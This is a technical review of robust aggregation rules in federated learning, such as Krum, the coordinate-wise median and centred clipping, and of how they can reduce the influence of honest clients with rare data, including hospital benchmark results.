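The other explanation is that Krum selects only one client in each round. If it chose at random among 90 clients, any particular client would have a 57% chance of never being selected in the 50 rounds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than the Southwest experiment, that Krum rejects clients for being unusual. It is stronger evidence of the damage Krum can do. When one client holds all the examples of some kind, a rule that applies one update per round can easily leave the model without them, whatever the reason for its choice.

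### When the attacker wants to harm one group

Krum can also protect a group when an attacker tries to make the model perform badly on that group. Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, tested an attack in which one malicious client sends updates that push the shared model towards high accuracy on some of the data and low accuracy on the rest.

The experiments used three datasets. On US census records, the attack was meant to lower accuracy for people recorded as female. On CIFAR-10, it favoured two of the ten classes. On Reddit comments, where the model predicts the next word, it was meant to lower accuracy after the word "I". The census and CIFAR-10 experiments had ten clients each, and the Reddit experiment had 10,000, of whom 100 took part in each round.

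The defences were Krum; trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter; and a weak form of differential privacy, which adds random noise. The table shows overall accuracy (%) and the change in the accuracy gap between the favoured data and the rest (percentage points). Each result is the median of three trials.

| Data | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Change in gap |
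|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | None | 84.8 | 81.6 | +53.4 |
| Census | Krum | 84.8 | 84.6 | −1.7 |
| Census | Trimmed mean | 84.8 | 84.8 | +1.8 |
| Census | Added noise | 75.7 | 76.4 | +2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 92.7 | 17.9 | +85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Krum | 91.6 | 63.8 | +6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 92.0 | 63.1 | +6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added noise | 93.6 | 17.6 | +85.3 |
| Reddit | None | 18.1 | 4.5 | +118.9 |
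| Reddit | Krum | 17.8 | 18.0 | −0.2 |
| Reddit | Trimmed mean | 18.1 | 17.9 | +0.2 |
| Reddit | Added noise | 8.6 | 4.5 | +108.4 |

The census result is the clearest case of a defence protecting a group. The gap did not grow with Krum, but without a defence it grew by 53.4 points while overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points.

Those two undefended figures are hard to reconcile if the harmed group was all the women in the dataset, about a third of it, because accuracy on men would have had to rise by almost 15 points. The measured group was probably smaller. The change of more than 100 points on Reddit is possible only if the gap was in the opposite direction before the attack.

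On CIFAR-10, Krum kept the gap from growing by more than 6.3 points, but overall accuracy still fell from 91.6% to 63.8%, so accuracy must have fallen on both parts of the data. If Krum had rejected the attacker in every round, accuracy should have stayed close to its usual level. Yet Rance and Svoboda also show that Krum consistently ranked the attacker last among the clients on this task. They do not explain the lost accuracy.

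Adding noise did nothing against the attack on CIFAR-10. It made a small difference on the census data, but this is not much of a success, because an attacker can't widen the gap much further if the model has learned almost nothing. The noisy model's accuracy was 75.7%. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn no more than $50,000 a year, so a model that predicted this for everyone would do about as well.

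In an earlier paper, *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning*, Rance and Svoboda (2023) measured the harm one client can do when there is no defence. They trained a CIFAR-10 model normally for 80 rounds with 30 clients before one of them attacked. Accuracy on the eight classes the attacker did not favour ended at 0.1%, compared with 85.7% in a model trained without the attack. The attacker generally has to send a large update to overpower so many honest clients, which helps explain why Krum can detect the update.

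Subtler attacks on a group may be harder to catch. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) describes malicious clients that increase the model's bias while preserving its overall accuracy. On one dataset, a single malicious client raised the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions by 19% under ordinary averaging and by 90% under FairTrade, another federated method. These increases are relative, and the dataset had very little bias to begin with, so the absolute harm may have been small. Still, Krum's success against one conspicuous attack doesn't show that it protects groups in general.

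### Unfairness from the defences themselves

Rance and Svoboda also measured how much the defences themselves changed the accuracy gap between common and uncommon census records. Krum increased the gap by a median of 0.53 points, trimmed mean by 1.95 and adding noise by 51.72. They did not measure this on CIFAR-10 or Reddit, because neither had an obvious split into such uneven groups.

Krum's half a point is tiny compared with the 53 points that the attack added. The large figure for noise is consistent with a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer and so is wrong about most people with the less common answer. Wang and colleagues had seen a milder version of this on CIFAR-10, where adding more noise reduced accuracy on all images, but most of all on the Southwest planes.

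In the census experiment every client had similar data, so Krum had no client with rare records to reject. To show what can happen when one client's data differs, Rance and Svoboda built a tiny dataset for six honest clients, based on the logical function OR. Half of each client's data was an input that all six shared. The other half was the same input for five of the clients, but the sixth had an input that no other client had.

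| Defence | All data | The five similar clients | The sixth client |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Trimmed mean | 92% | 100% | 50% |

Both defences treated the sixth client as malicious, so the model never learned the input that only this client had. Giving rare clients extra weight afterwards would not help, because the defences have already removed their updates. The dataset is artificial and designed so that losing one client means losing one input completely. In real data, other clients would often have similar inputs.

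Real clients can still differ in less extreme ways. On CIFAR-10, Rance and Svoboda found that Krum consistently ranked some honest clients below others even though the data were distributed at random. Krum may therefore select the same clients repeatedly, instead of selecting each about equally often over many rounds.

They also argue that no outlier detector could solve the problem in every case. Suppose the server accepts the sixth client's update. In a different task where that client's answer was wrong, the same update would be an attack, and a server that checks only updates would still accept it. So for some datasets, a detector that checks only updates must either reject some honest clients or accept some attacks.

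This argument applies to a server with no other information about the task. With a small trusted test set, the server could check whether an update gives the right answers. Rance and Svoboda tried a related idea, rejecting clients whose updates make the model less fair across known groups. Under attack on CIFAR-10, the gap grew by 0.34 points with their method and by 6.3 with Krum.

But this defence also failed on a small artificial dataset, this time based on the XOR function. One client in six had an input that the others lacked, and accuracy on that client's data fell to 75%. An update based on new data can make the model less fair before it leads to a better result. The defence looks only one round ahead, so it rejects such updates.

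### How strong the dilemma is

Rance and Svoboda conclude from these results that anyone who wants to train a fair model on private data faces a dilemma. A malicious client can make the model unfair if there is no robust rule, but a robust rule may itself make the model unfair by excluding honest clients with uncommon data.

These two risks look unequal in the paper's own figures. On the census data, Krum prevented a 53-point increase in the gap and did about half a point of harm, so using it was clearly better. The paper accepts that a robust method can cause negligible unfairness on some tasks, but claims that no known method does so reliably on every task and that it is hard to predict which tasks will cause problems.

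The attack experiments also favour the defences. When all clients have similar data, honest updates lie close together and the attacker's stands out. Rejecting an honest client by mistake also does little harm, since the model can learn the same things from the others.

Rance and Svoboda repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with different mixes of classes on different clients. The attack became weaker as the clients' data became more varied, but it still worked. They ran this test without any defence, so they did not measure whether Krum would still protect the targeted group. They expect varied data to make attackers harder to detect.

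The hardest case for Krum would be one in which few clients hold the attacked group's data. If one of the ten clients in the census experiment had held most of the women's records, Krum might have rejected that client along with the attacker. Accuracy for women could then have fallen because the model had too few of their records to learn from. Whether women would still have been better off than with no defence depends on how much the model could have learned about them from the other clients' data. Neither Rance and Svoboda nor Wang and colleagues tested this case.

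## Median and trimmed mean when few clients hold the rare data

Krum accepts or rejects a client's whole update. The *coordinate-wise median* and the *trimmed mean* handle each parameter separately, so a client can lose its influence over some parameters and keep it over others. If client *i* proposes the change $u_{i,j}$ to parameter *j*, the median rule changes that parameter by

$$\text{median}(u_{1,j}, \dots, u_{n,j})$$

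The trimmed mean drops the *b* highest and *b* lowest values and averages the rest. Both it and the median are useful against attackers. If four of ten clients are attackers, the median will still lie within the range of the honest values, whatever numbers the attackers send.

### One parameter and ten clients

Suppose a parameter matters only for a rare kind of input. Nine clients have no such inputs and send an update of 0, while the tenth has some and sends 5. The mean is 0.5, but the median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean, even if it drops only one value from each end. The shared model therefore learns nothing from the tenth client's rare examples, even though that client took part in the round and nobody deleted any training data.

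More rounds help with averaging but not with the median. If the tenth client sends the full change it still needs each round, averaging closes 10% of the remaining gap per round and about 90% of the original gap in 22 rounds, while the median leaves the gap unchanged.

In practice, the other nine clients would send slightly different values. If these vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the tenth client's 5 raises the median by about 0.14 on average, and a value of 500 would raise it by the same amount. The tenth client therefore has some influence on the median, but how much depends on the variation among the other nine values, not on the size of the change that would suit its own data.

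The result also depends on how many clients need the change:

| Clients sending 5 | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.33 |

The median follows the majority of clients, regardless of how many examples each one has. A client with a thousand rare examples may have no effect on the result, because six clients with only ten examples each outnumber it.

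### SparseFed applies only the largest changes

Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, designed a defence for training on many thousands of phones. They point out that honest updates from such varied devices can lie far apart, so removing outliers may not work well. SparseFed keeps every client but limits what each can do:

1. Each client shrinks its update if it is longer than a set limit.
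2. The server averages the updates and adds the result to a running total of changes it has not yet applied.
3. It applies the *k* largest changes in that total and resets those entries to zero.
4. The other changes stay in the total for later rounds.

Panda and colleagues expect attackers to change parameters that most clients leave alone, so that their changes seldom rank among the largest. A client with rare data may change such parameters too, but its changes add up in the running total and can eventually become large enough to apply. Suppose the server applies only the largest total each round and then resets it to zero. If a common parameter gains 1.8 each round and a rare one gains 0.5, the server applies the common change for three rounds. In the fourth round the rare total reaches 2.0, and the server applies all of it. A persistent attacker's changes would also be applied after a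 delay.

The method comes with a guarantee. If an attacker can add at most ρ to the combined update in each round, the final model moves by no more than

$$\Lambda\,(1+wc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho+2\gamma)$$

where Λ is the sum of the learning rates, *c* limits how fast the gradients change as the model changes, and γ limits how much of each round's update the server holds back. The number *w* is either 2*k* or the total number of parameters, whichever is smaller, so applying fewer changes can tighten the limit. The guarantee holds whether the added change is malicious or honest, so it also limits what one client with rare data can teach the model. The true influence could be far below this limit, which may be loose.

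According to Panda and colleagues, SparseFed never cost more than 1% of overall test accuracy on four image datasets and one text dataset.

### What the three rules cost the worst group

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured how much accuracy the worst group lost under each defence, compared with federated averaging. They simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The trimmed mean dropped the two highest and two lowest values of each parameter. SparseFed updated 400,000 parameters per round, less than 5% of the total. In most runs all clients had similar data (IID), but in one SparseFed setting only ten of the 100 clients had any examples from the rare groups (non-IID). The figures are percentage points, with standard deviations over three runs.

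| Defence | Clients' data | Fall in worst-group accuracy | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | IID | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | IID | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed, no momentum | IID | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed, momentum | IID | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed, momentum | Non-IID | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

The median gives the clearest result. Worst-group accuracy fell by more than five standard errors, while overall accuracy rose slightly.

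The other rows are harder to interpret. Overall accuracy fell by more than ten points in each, so some of the worst group's loss may come from a model that was worse in general. The trimmed mean also did more damage than the median, which is odd because it kept six of the ten values and should behave more like averaging, as it does in the ten-client example. The paper doesn't explain this. For SparseFed, the runs varied so much that the 12-point difference between the IID and non-IID settings has a standard error of about 19 points, so we can't tell from it whether concentrating the rare data on ten clients makes things worse.

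For this experiment, the paper does not name a dataset or an attack, and it reports no attack success rates. The table therefore shows how much the defences reduce accuracy, but not whether they stop any attack.

Even an IID split can leave most clients without rare data, depending on the dataset. If Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues divided Waterbirds evenly at random, each client had about 48 images, and only about 43 of the 100 clients had any waterbirds on land. If they divided CelebA this way instead, each client had about 14 blond men, which would make the median's effect more surprising.

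They did not test the median or the trimmed mean in the non-IID setting, but a simple calculation suggests that both would do badly there. When the server draws ten clients at random from 100, and ten of the 100 have rare data:

- 33% of rounds include none of those ten clients;
- 61% include one or two, whose changes the trimmed mean can drop completely;
- 6% include three or more;
- only about one round in 1,500 includes five or more, the number needed to move the median in the ten-client example.

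Small samples also make defence harder because they can contain a much larger share of attackers than the whole population does (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*). Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious and training lasts 100 rounds. Under the paper's formula, the server can draw 30 clients per round and tolerate 12 attackers among them, with 99% confidence that no round will contain more. A trimmed mean would then drop the 12 highest and 12 lowest of the 30 values. An average round would include only three clients with rare data, and whenever those three sent the highest values, the rule would drop all of them.

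### Lost classes with no attacker present

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 honest clients. They made each digit rarer than the one before and gave different clients different digits. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the median reached only 80.4%. When the clients had similar data, the median reached 97.7%.

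According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a model that scores below 90% in this test has learned only the two or three most common digits. Such a model would score at most 30% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit, so the test set must have been unbalanced too. The model that scored 80.4% may therefore have failed completely on seven or eight of the ten digits.

*BOBA* (2024) reports a similar problem when no class is rare overall but each client has only a few classes. It measures the *maximum recall drop*, the largest fall in any class's recall compared with averaging. Recall is the share of a class's test examples that the model gets right. The experiments used 100 clients for the two image datasets and 160 for AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, with no attackers. The table gives accuracy (%) followed by maximum recall drop (percentage points), averaged over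 ten runs.

| Rule | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 90.7 / – | 70.2 / – | 88.3 / – |
| Median | 64.7 / 75.4 | 19.7 / 81.4 | 82.9 / 10.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7 / 72.3 | 29.8 / 79.2 | 87.0 / 5.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.3 / 20.1 | 69.7 / 9.4 | 88.0 / 5.3 |
| Geometric median | 90.2 / 6.1 | 69.9 / 4.1 | 88.3 / 0.5 |
| BOBA | 90.5 / 4.5 | 69.6 / 2.6 | 88.3 / 0.4 |

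On both image datasets, the median and the trimmed mean left at least one class almost unlearned. The damage was much smaller on AG-News, perhaps because it has only four topics, so a larger share of clients hold each one. On MNIST, Multi-Krum's overall accuracy was only 1.4 points below that of averaging, but its accuracy on one digit was 20 points lower.

The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, did much better here than the coordinate-wise median. It is a single weighted average in which every client has some weight. But it reached only 82.6% in the experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, so it may do well only when the classes are similar in size.

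Robust rules can also be unfair in decentralised training, where clients exchange models directly with their neighbours in a network instead of through a central server. *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) tested six robust methods on three image datasets, with various attacks and network layouts. All six were less fair to groups than weighted averaging, to varying degrees, even without an attack. More sophisticated attacks made the unfairness worse. According to the paper, the methods are unfair because they treat unusual updates as malicious, which is also the cause of Krum's rejections.

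Attackers can exploit the weakness without sending anything unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues had five malicious clients out of 25 copy the updates of one honest client. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, and the extra copies reduce the influence of clients with other data. With the digits divided between clients by class, averaging reached 92.7% accuracy, while the median fell to 64.3% and Krum to 37.3%. A robust rule can therefore be less secure than averaging. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, by Peng, Li and Ling, makes a similar case for attackers who can only change labels.

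### Adding privacy noise to the median

In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026), ten clients trained a model to detect attacks on computer networks, including some kinds that were very rare in the data. The clients added random noise to their gradients for privacy, and the updates were combined using the median. A smaller privacy parameter ε meant more noise. Tory and colleagues suspected that the noise would make honest updates about rare attacks harder to tell from malicious ones, and that the median would therefore suppress the honest updates.

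Fairness here is the lowest detection rate for any kind of attack divided by the highest. With a standard network and no malicious clients, this ratio was 0.75 without noise, 0.47 at ε = 3 and 0.20 at ε = 1. In an earlier run at ε = 1, the model had failed almost completely, largely because the learning rate was too high for so much noise.

The remaining loss is hard to interpret because the rarest kind of attack, computer worms, had only five examples. Detecting one of them gives a rate of 20%, and detecting a second would double both the rate and the fairness ratio. At ε = 1, the ratio doubled to 0.41 when 40% of the clients flipped their labels. There is no obvious reason for poisoning to make the model fairer, and one more detected worm could explain the change. The figure for shellcode, another rare kind, is more reliable because it is based on 80 examples, of which the model detected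 52.5% at ε = 1.

The class-by-class tests all used the median, so they can't separate the median's effect from that of the noise. The ratio of 0.75 without noise suggests that the noise caused most of the harm. Tory and colleagues also gave all ten clients similar data, and they expect worse losses where only a few clients see the rare attacks.

### Bucketing: averaging before taking the median

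To reduce the harm to clients with unusual data, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed *bucketing*. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to those averages. The averaging mixes updates from unusual data with more common ones before the rule screens for outliers.

In the ten-client example, where one client sends 5, the size of the buckets determines the result:

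| Clients per bucket | Number of buckets | Median of the buckets | Attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bucketing) | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the ten clients are grouped in pairs, one bucket averages 2.5 and the other four average 0, so the median is still 0. Only buckets of five recover the 0.5 that plain averaging gives. But that leaves two buckets, and the median of two values is their average, so a single attacker can control it.

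Pairs do help if three or four clients need the change. With three, the median is 2.5 whenever they land in different buckets, which happens in two thirds of rounds, so the average result is 1.67, close to the true mean of 1.5. With four, the average result is 2.38 and the true mean is 2.0. Without bucketing, the median would be 0 in both cases. Pairing therefore means that three clients can move the result instead of five, but this applies to attackers as well as to honest clients.

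Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. With *s* clients per bucket, the expected variation between honest buckets falls by a factor of *s*, but the share of buckets that contain an attacker can be up to *s* times the share of attackers among the clients. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that this reduction holds only on average. In an unlucky round, bucketing may not make the honest inputs any more alike, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. In the example with three unusual clients, the unlucky rounds are the one-third of rounds in which two of them share a bucket.

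In the unbalanced digit experiment, pairs raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%, which suggests that the model had learned some of the rarer digits. But its accuracy was still about three points below that of averaging, and on such an unbalanced test set that gap could include most of the examples of the rarest digits.

The experiments in *BOBA* show how much security bucketing can cost. The paper tried pairs with Multi-Krum and recorded both the largest loss for any class without attackers and the lowest accuracy under three attacks:

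| Dataset | Largest class loss: Multi-Krum | Largest class loss: with pairs | Lowest accuracy under attack: Multi-Krum | Lowest accuracy under attack: with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.1 | 5.2 | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 54.8 | 24.3 |
| AG-News | 5.3 | 3.5 | 77.0 | 9.3 |

On MNIST, bucketing cut the class loss by three quarters and barely weakened security. On AG-News, it recovered less than two points for the worst class, while accuracy under the worst attack fell from 77.0% to 9.3%. In the AG-News test, 54 of the 214 clients were malicious, so random pairing puts at least one attacker in about 44% of the buckets.

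*Centred clipping* limits an unusual update without ignoring it. It starts from a guess of the average update, moves any update that lies more than a set distance from the guess back to that distance, and then averages them all. In the ten-client example, with a guess of 0 and a limit of 1, the client that sends 5 counts as 1 and the result is 0.1. Karimireddy and colleagues found that this rule reached 98.8% on the unbalanced digits, as good as averaging. But the server has to choose the limit, and a large limit makes the rule nearly the same as averaging when nobody attacks.

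BOBA's method uses a small trusted set, with 20 examples per class for the image tasks. It assumes an honest client's update is a mixture of the updates the individual classes would produce. The server removes any part of an update that doesn't fit such a mixture, estimates each client's mix of classes, and rejects clients whose estimated share of some class is far below zero. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was at least 68.2% under all three attacks, compared with 54.8% for the next best rule.

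BOBA protects clients with an unusual mix of labels, but may not protect a small group within a class. A client whose waterbirds all stand on land has ordinary labels but unusual images. What the model could learn from those images may not fit the mixture BOBA assumes, and the server would then discard that information even if it accepted the client.

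## Hospitals training together: who loses influence

Most of the federated experiments so far divided a standard dataset among simulated clients, but hospitals that train a model together are usually few and very unequal in size. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets from four to six real hospitals or regions, and measured how much each site influenced the shared model.

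### Three datasets and 54,214 training runs

The data come from a benchmark that Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues (2022), in *FLamby*, built from medical records and images, keeping the original divisions between institutions:

- **Heart disease:** The model predicts whether a patient has heart disease, using records from four hospitals.
- **Breast cancer:** The model ranks patients by their risk of death, using records from four regions of the United States, Canada and Europe. Its score is the share of comparable pairs of patients that it ranks in the right order.
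- **Skin lesions:** The model sorts images into eight kinds of lesion. Its score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of its recall on each kind, so a rare kind counts as much as a common one.

| Dataset | Client | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Cleveland | 199 | 40.9% |
| Heart | Hungary | 172 | 35.4% |
| Heart | Long Beach | 85 | 17.5% |
| Heart | Switzerland | 30 | 6.2% |
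| Skin | Barcelona | 9,930 | 53.4% |
| Skin | Vienna, MoleMax camera | 3,163 | 17.0% |
| Skin | Vienna, DermLite camera | 2,691 | 14.5% |
| Skin | Queensland | 1,807 | 9.7% |
| Skin | New York | 655 | 3.5% |
| Skin | Vienna, Heine camera | 351 | 1.9% |

The six skin "centres" are really four institutions, because the benchmark counts each of Vienna's three camera systems as a separate client.

The eight rules were federated averaging (FedAvg), the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping. Malkani ran the rules with equal weights and again with weights proportional to each client's number of training examples. Every client and every pair of clients took a turn as the attacker. Malkani repeated most settings with 20 random seeds, for a total of 54,214 training runs.

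Some rules can't work with only four hospitals. To tolerate one attacker, Krum needs at least five, and Bulyan, which applies a trimmed mean to updates that Krum has selected, needs at least seven. With four hospitals, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values averages the middle two, so it equals the median.

Each run produced an average score and the score of the worst-served honest client. Malkani also calculated each client's *relative influence*

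$$r_i = \frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the share of the combined update that client *i* determines and $b_i$ is its nominal share. The nominal share is 1/*n* with equal weights, or the client's share of the training data with sample-size weights. A value of 0.5 means that the rule gives a client half of its nominal influence.

### The geometric median

If client *i* sends the update $u_i$ and has weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, the geometric median is the point *z* that minimises the weighted total distance

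$$\sum_i \alpha_i \lVert z - u_i \rVert$$

Each client in effect pulls the result towards its own update with a force equal to its weight, regardless of distance. Ordinary averaging minimises the squared distances, so the pull grows with distance and an attacker gains influence by sending an extreme update.

The pulls cancel out at the geometric median. If the result does not coincide with any client's update, this means that

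$$z = \frac{\sum_i (\alpha_i/d_i)\, u_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i/d_i}, \qquad d_i = \lVert z - u_i \rVert$$

so the result is a weighted average in which a client's influence is inversely proportional to its distance. Since the distances depend on the result, the server starts from a guess and recalculates the weights a few times. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, showed that it can do this using only securely computed averages, without seeing any individual update.

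Suppose five of six equally weighted clients are the same distance from the result, and the sixth, an honest hospital with unusual patients, is twice as far away. The sixth then has 9.1% of the influence instead of 16.7%, a relative influence of 0.55.

The protection against attackers lasts only while they hold less than half the total weight. If their share is θ and every honest update lies within a distance *R* of some reference point, the geometric median lies within

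$$2\,\frac{1-\theta}{1-2\theta}\,R$$

of that point. The factor is 2.5 for one attacker among six equal clients and 11 for attackers with 45% of the weight. At 50% there is no limit.

### Centred clipping

The guess *v* from which centred clipping starts is normally the previous round's result. The server then computes

$$v + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(u_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

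where the radius τ is the largest distance at which an update counts in full. A client at a distance of 2τ counts for half. Attackers with a share δ of the weight can therefore add at most δτ to the movement away from *v*, whatever they send.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) reports the same contrast as the bucketing experiments. On unbalanced digit data, clipping coped with the imbalance, while the geometric median learned only the two most common digits. The paper's proof that clipping resists attackers assumes that honest clients have similar data and that at most 10% of clients are malicious. One malicious hospital among six is already 17%, so for small groups of hospitals the evidence has to come from experiments.

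### How 53.4% of the data becomes all of the influence

With plain averaging, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients raised the average score by 3.4 points on heart disease, 0.6 on breast cancer and 5.2 on skin lesions. On heart disease, however, it lowered the accuracy of the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%.

Adding the weights to a median is riskier. A weighted median sorts the clients' values for a parameter, adds up their weights from the lowest value upwards, and uses the value at which the sum reaches half of the total. The other five skin centres have only 46.6% of the weight between them, so the result is always Barcelona's value, even if it is the lowest or highest. The weighted geometric median also always equals Barcelona's update, because the combined pull of the others is at most 0.466, which is too weak to move the result.

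The measured influence matches this. Barcelona's relative influence was 1.87 (1/0.534), meaning that it determined the whole update. The other five centres had relative influences between 0.00 and 0.01. Switching from weighted averaging to the weighted median reduced accuracy from 74.3% to 43.1% on images from Vienna's MoleMax camera, and from 48.8% to 33.5% on images from New York.

Balanced accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between the two medians. It was 48.9% under the weighted median and 44.3% under the unweighted one, so a designer looking only at this score would choose the weighted version, in which one hospital, Barcelona, decides everything. Barcelona also supplied 53% of the test images.

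On heart disease, no hospital has a majority, but Switzerland still had a relative influence of exactly zero under the weighted median. This follows from the hospitals' sizes alone. The four hospitals have 486 training records, so the halfway point is 243. For Switzerland's 30 records to contain it, the hospitals with lower values would need between 213 and 242 records. The other three hospitals have 199, 172 and 85 records, and no combination of these falls in that range. Any two of those three hospitals have a majority between them, so the weighted median is the same as their unweighted median, and Cleveland gets no more weight than Long Beach despite having more than twice as many records.

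The worst-served hospital's accuracy was 58.8% under this rule, compared with 69.8% under the unweighted median. Malkani links the low figure to Switzerland's exclusion. The exclusion may not fully explain it, since accuracy at the worst-served hospital, Long Beach, was also low under weighted averaging.

*Federated Learning* (2021) warns that when updates are weighted by dataset size, an unreliable client can also report a false size to change how the server combines them. If Switzerland claimed 457 records instead of 30, it would have more than half the total and would determine the weighted median. Malkani assumes that every hospital reports its true size.

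### Who loses influence when weights are equal

With equal weights, no hospital dictates the result, but the rules still discount some of them. This table shows the client with the least influence under each rule when nobody attacks:

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Switzerland, 0.49 | US South, 0.64 | Barcelona, 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Switzerland, 0.49 | US South, 0.80 | Barcelona, 0.63 |
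| Geometric median | Switzerland, 0.66 | US West, 0.40 | Barcelona, 0.43 |
| Centred clipping | Switzerland, 0.64 | US West, 0.87 | Barcelona, 0.83 |

The smallest hospital loses influence on heart disease, but on skin lesions the largest centre, Barcelona, does. The median and the geometric median also raised the relative influence of the smallest skin centre, Vienna's Heine camera, to between 1.56 and 1.67. The camera's 351 images determined more than a quarter of each update, while Barcelona's 9,930 determined about 8% or less.

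The two discounted hospitals both sent updates that were far from the others. Cyffers and colleagues describe the Swiss hospital as specialising in major heart disease, so its patients differ from those elsewhere. They also found that Barcelona's images differ greatly from those of the other centres, while the four smallest centres have very similar images. Those four are a majority of the six clients. Two of them are the DermLite and Heine cameras, both from Vienna, so Barcelona looks like an outlier partly because the benchmark counts cameras as separate clients.

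Across all three datasets, clients with more distant updates tended to have less influence under these four rules, with rank correlations between −0.49 and −1.00. The correlation between size and influence was positive on heart disease and negative on the other two. These correlations are weak evidence because they rest on four or six clients. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the strongest one for size was −0.77. On breast cancer, the largest region did not lose the most influence. The direct measurements for Switzerland and Barcelona are more convincing than a general claim about size.

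Some defences assume that large honest clients will be close to the rest. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) argues that an honest client's distance from the true gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its number of examples, so it sets a stricter limit for larger clients. This is reasonable if the distance comes from random sampling. But collecting more images in Barcelona does not make them look more like Vienna's, so a stricter limit could reduce Barcelona's influence even further.

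Krum, which picks a single update per round, gave the most extreme results. On breast cancer, it gave Canada about 73% of the total influence, 4.4 times its nominal share, although Canada was the smallest region, with 40 training patients. The average score was 13 points lower than with FedAvg.

### The cost when nobody attacks

A client that loses influence does not always get a worse model. The table gives the average score, followed by the worst client's score. All clients have equal weight, and the server defends against an attacker even though none is present. Scores are percentages, and for breast cancer they are the share of patient pairs ranked correctly.

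| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.9 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 43.8 |
| Median | 72.8 / 69.8 | 79.2 / 65.6 | 44.3 / 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 / 69.8 | 80.5 / 66.3 | 46.5 / 39.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 / 65.8 | 79.7 / 64.4 | 44.2 / 37.8 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 / 70.7 | 81.9 / 64.3 | 49.4 / 43.5 |
| Multi-Krum | – | 81.2 / 63.8 | 48.0 / 36.8 |
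| Krum | – | 69.0 / 51.1 | 23.2 / 17.7 |

On skin lesions, the median lowered the worst centre's score by 6.7 points and the average by 5.3. A designer would notice the problem from the average alone, unlike in the filtering experiments on faces, where the overall score did not reveal the damage. Multi-Krum never selected the Queensland centre, and its damage is harder to see because its average was only 1.6 points below FedAvg's, while its worst centre's score was 7.0 points lower.

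On heart disease, the median halved Switzerland's influence but raised the lowest accuracy at any hospital from 66.6%, for Hungary under FedAvg, to 69.8%. Equal weights give Switzerland's 30 records as much weight as Hungary's 172, so reducing Switzerland's influence may have corrected this imbalance. The gain is small, since 3.2 points is about three people at a hospital with 89 test patients, the number Hungary has.

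Centred clipping scored within 0.3 points of FedAvg on breast cancer and skin lesions, and better than FedAvg on heart disease. This may be because clipping reduced influence less than the median did. Barcelona kept 83% of its nominal influence under clipping, but only 48% under the median. How much clipping discounts a client depends on the radius. Malkani started with the typical distance of honest updates and adjusted the radius only if that clearly improved accuracy on validation data. In a real deployment, whoever sets the radius might not know which updates are honest.

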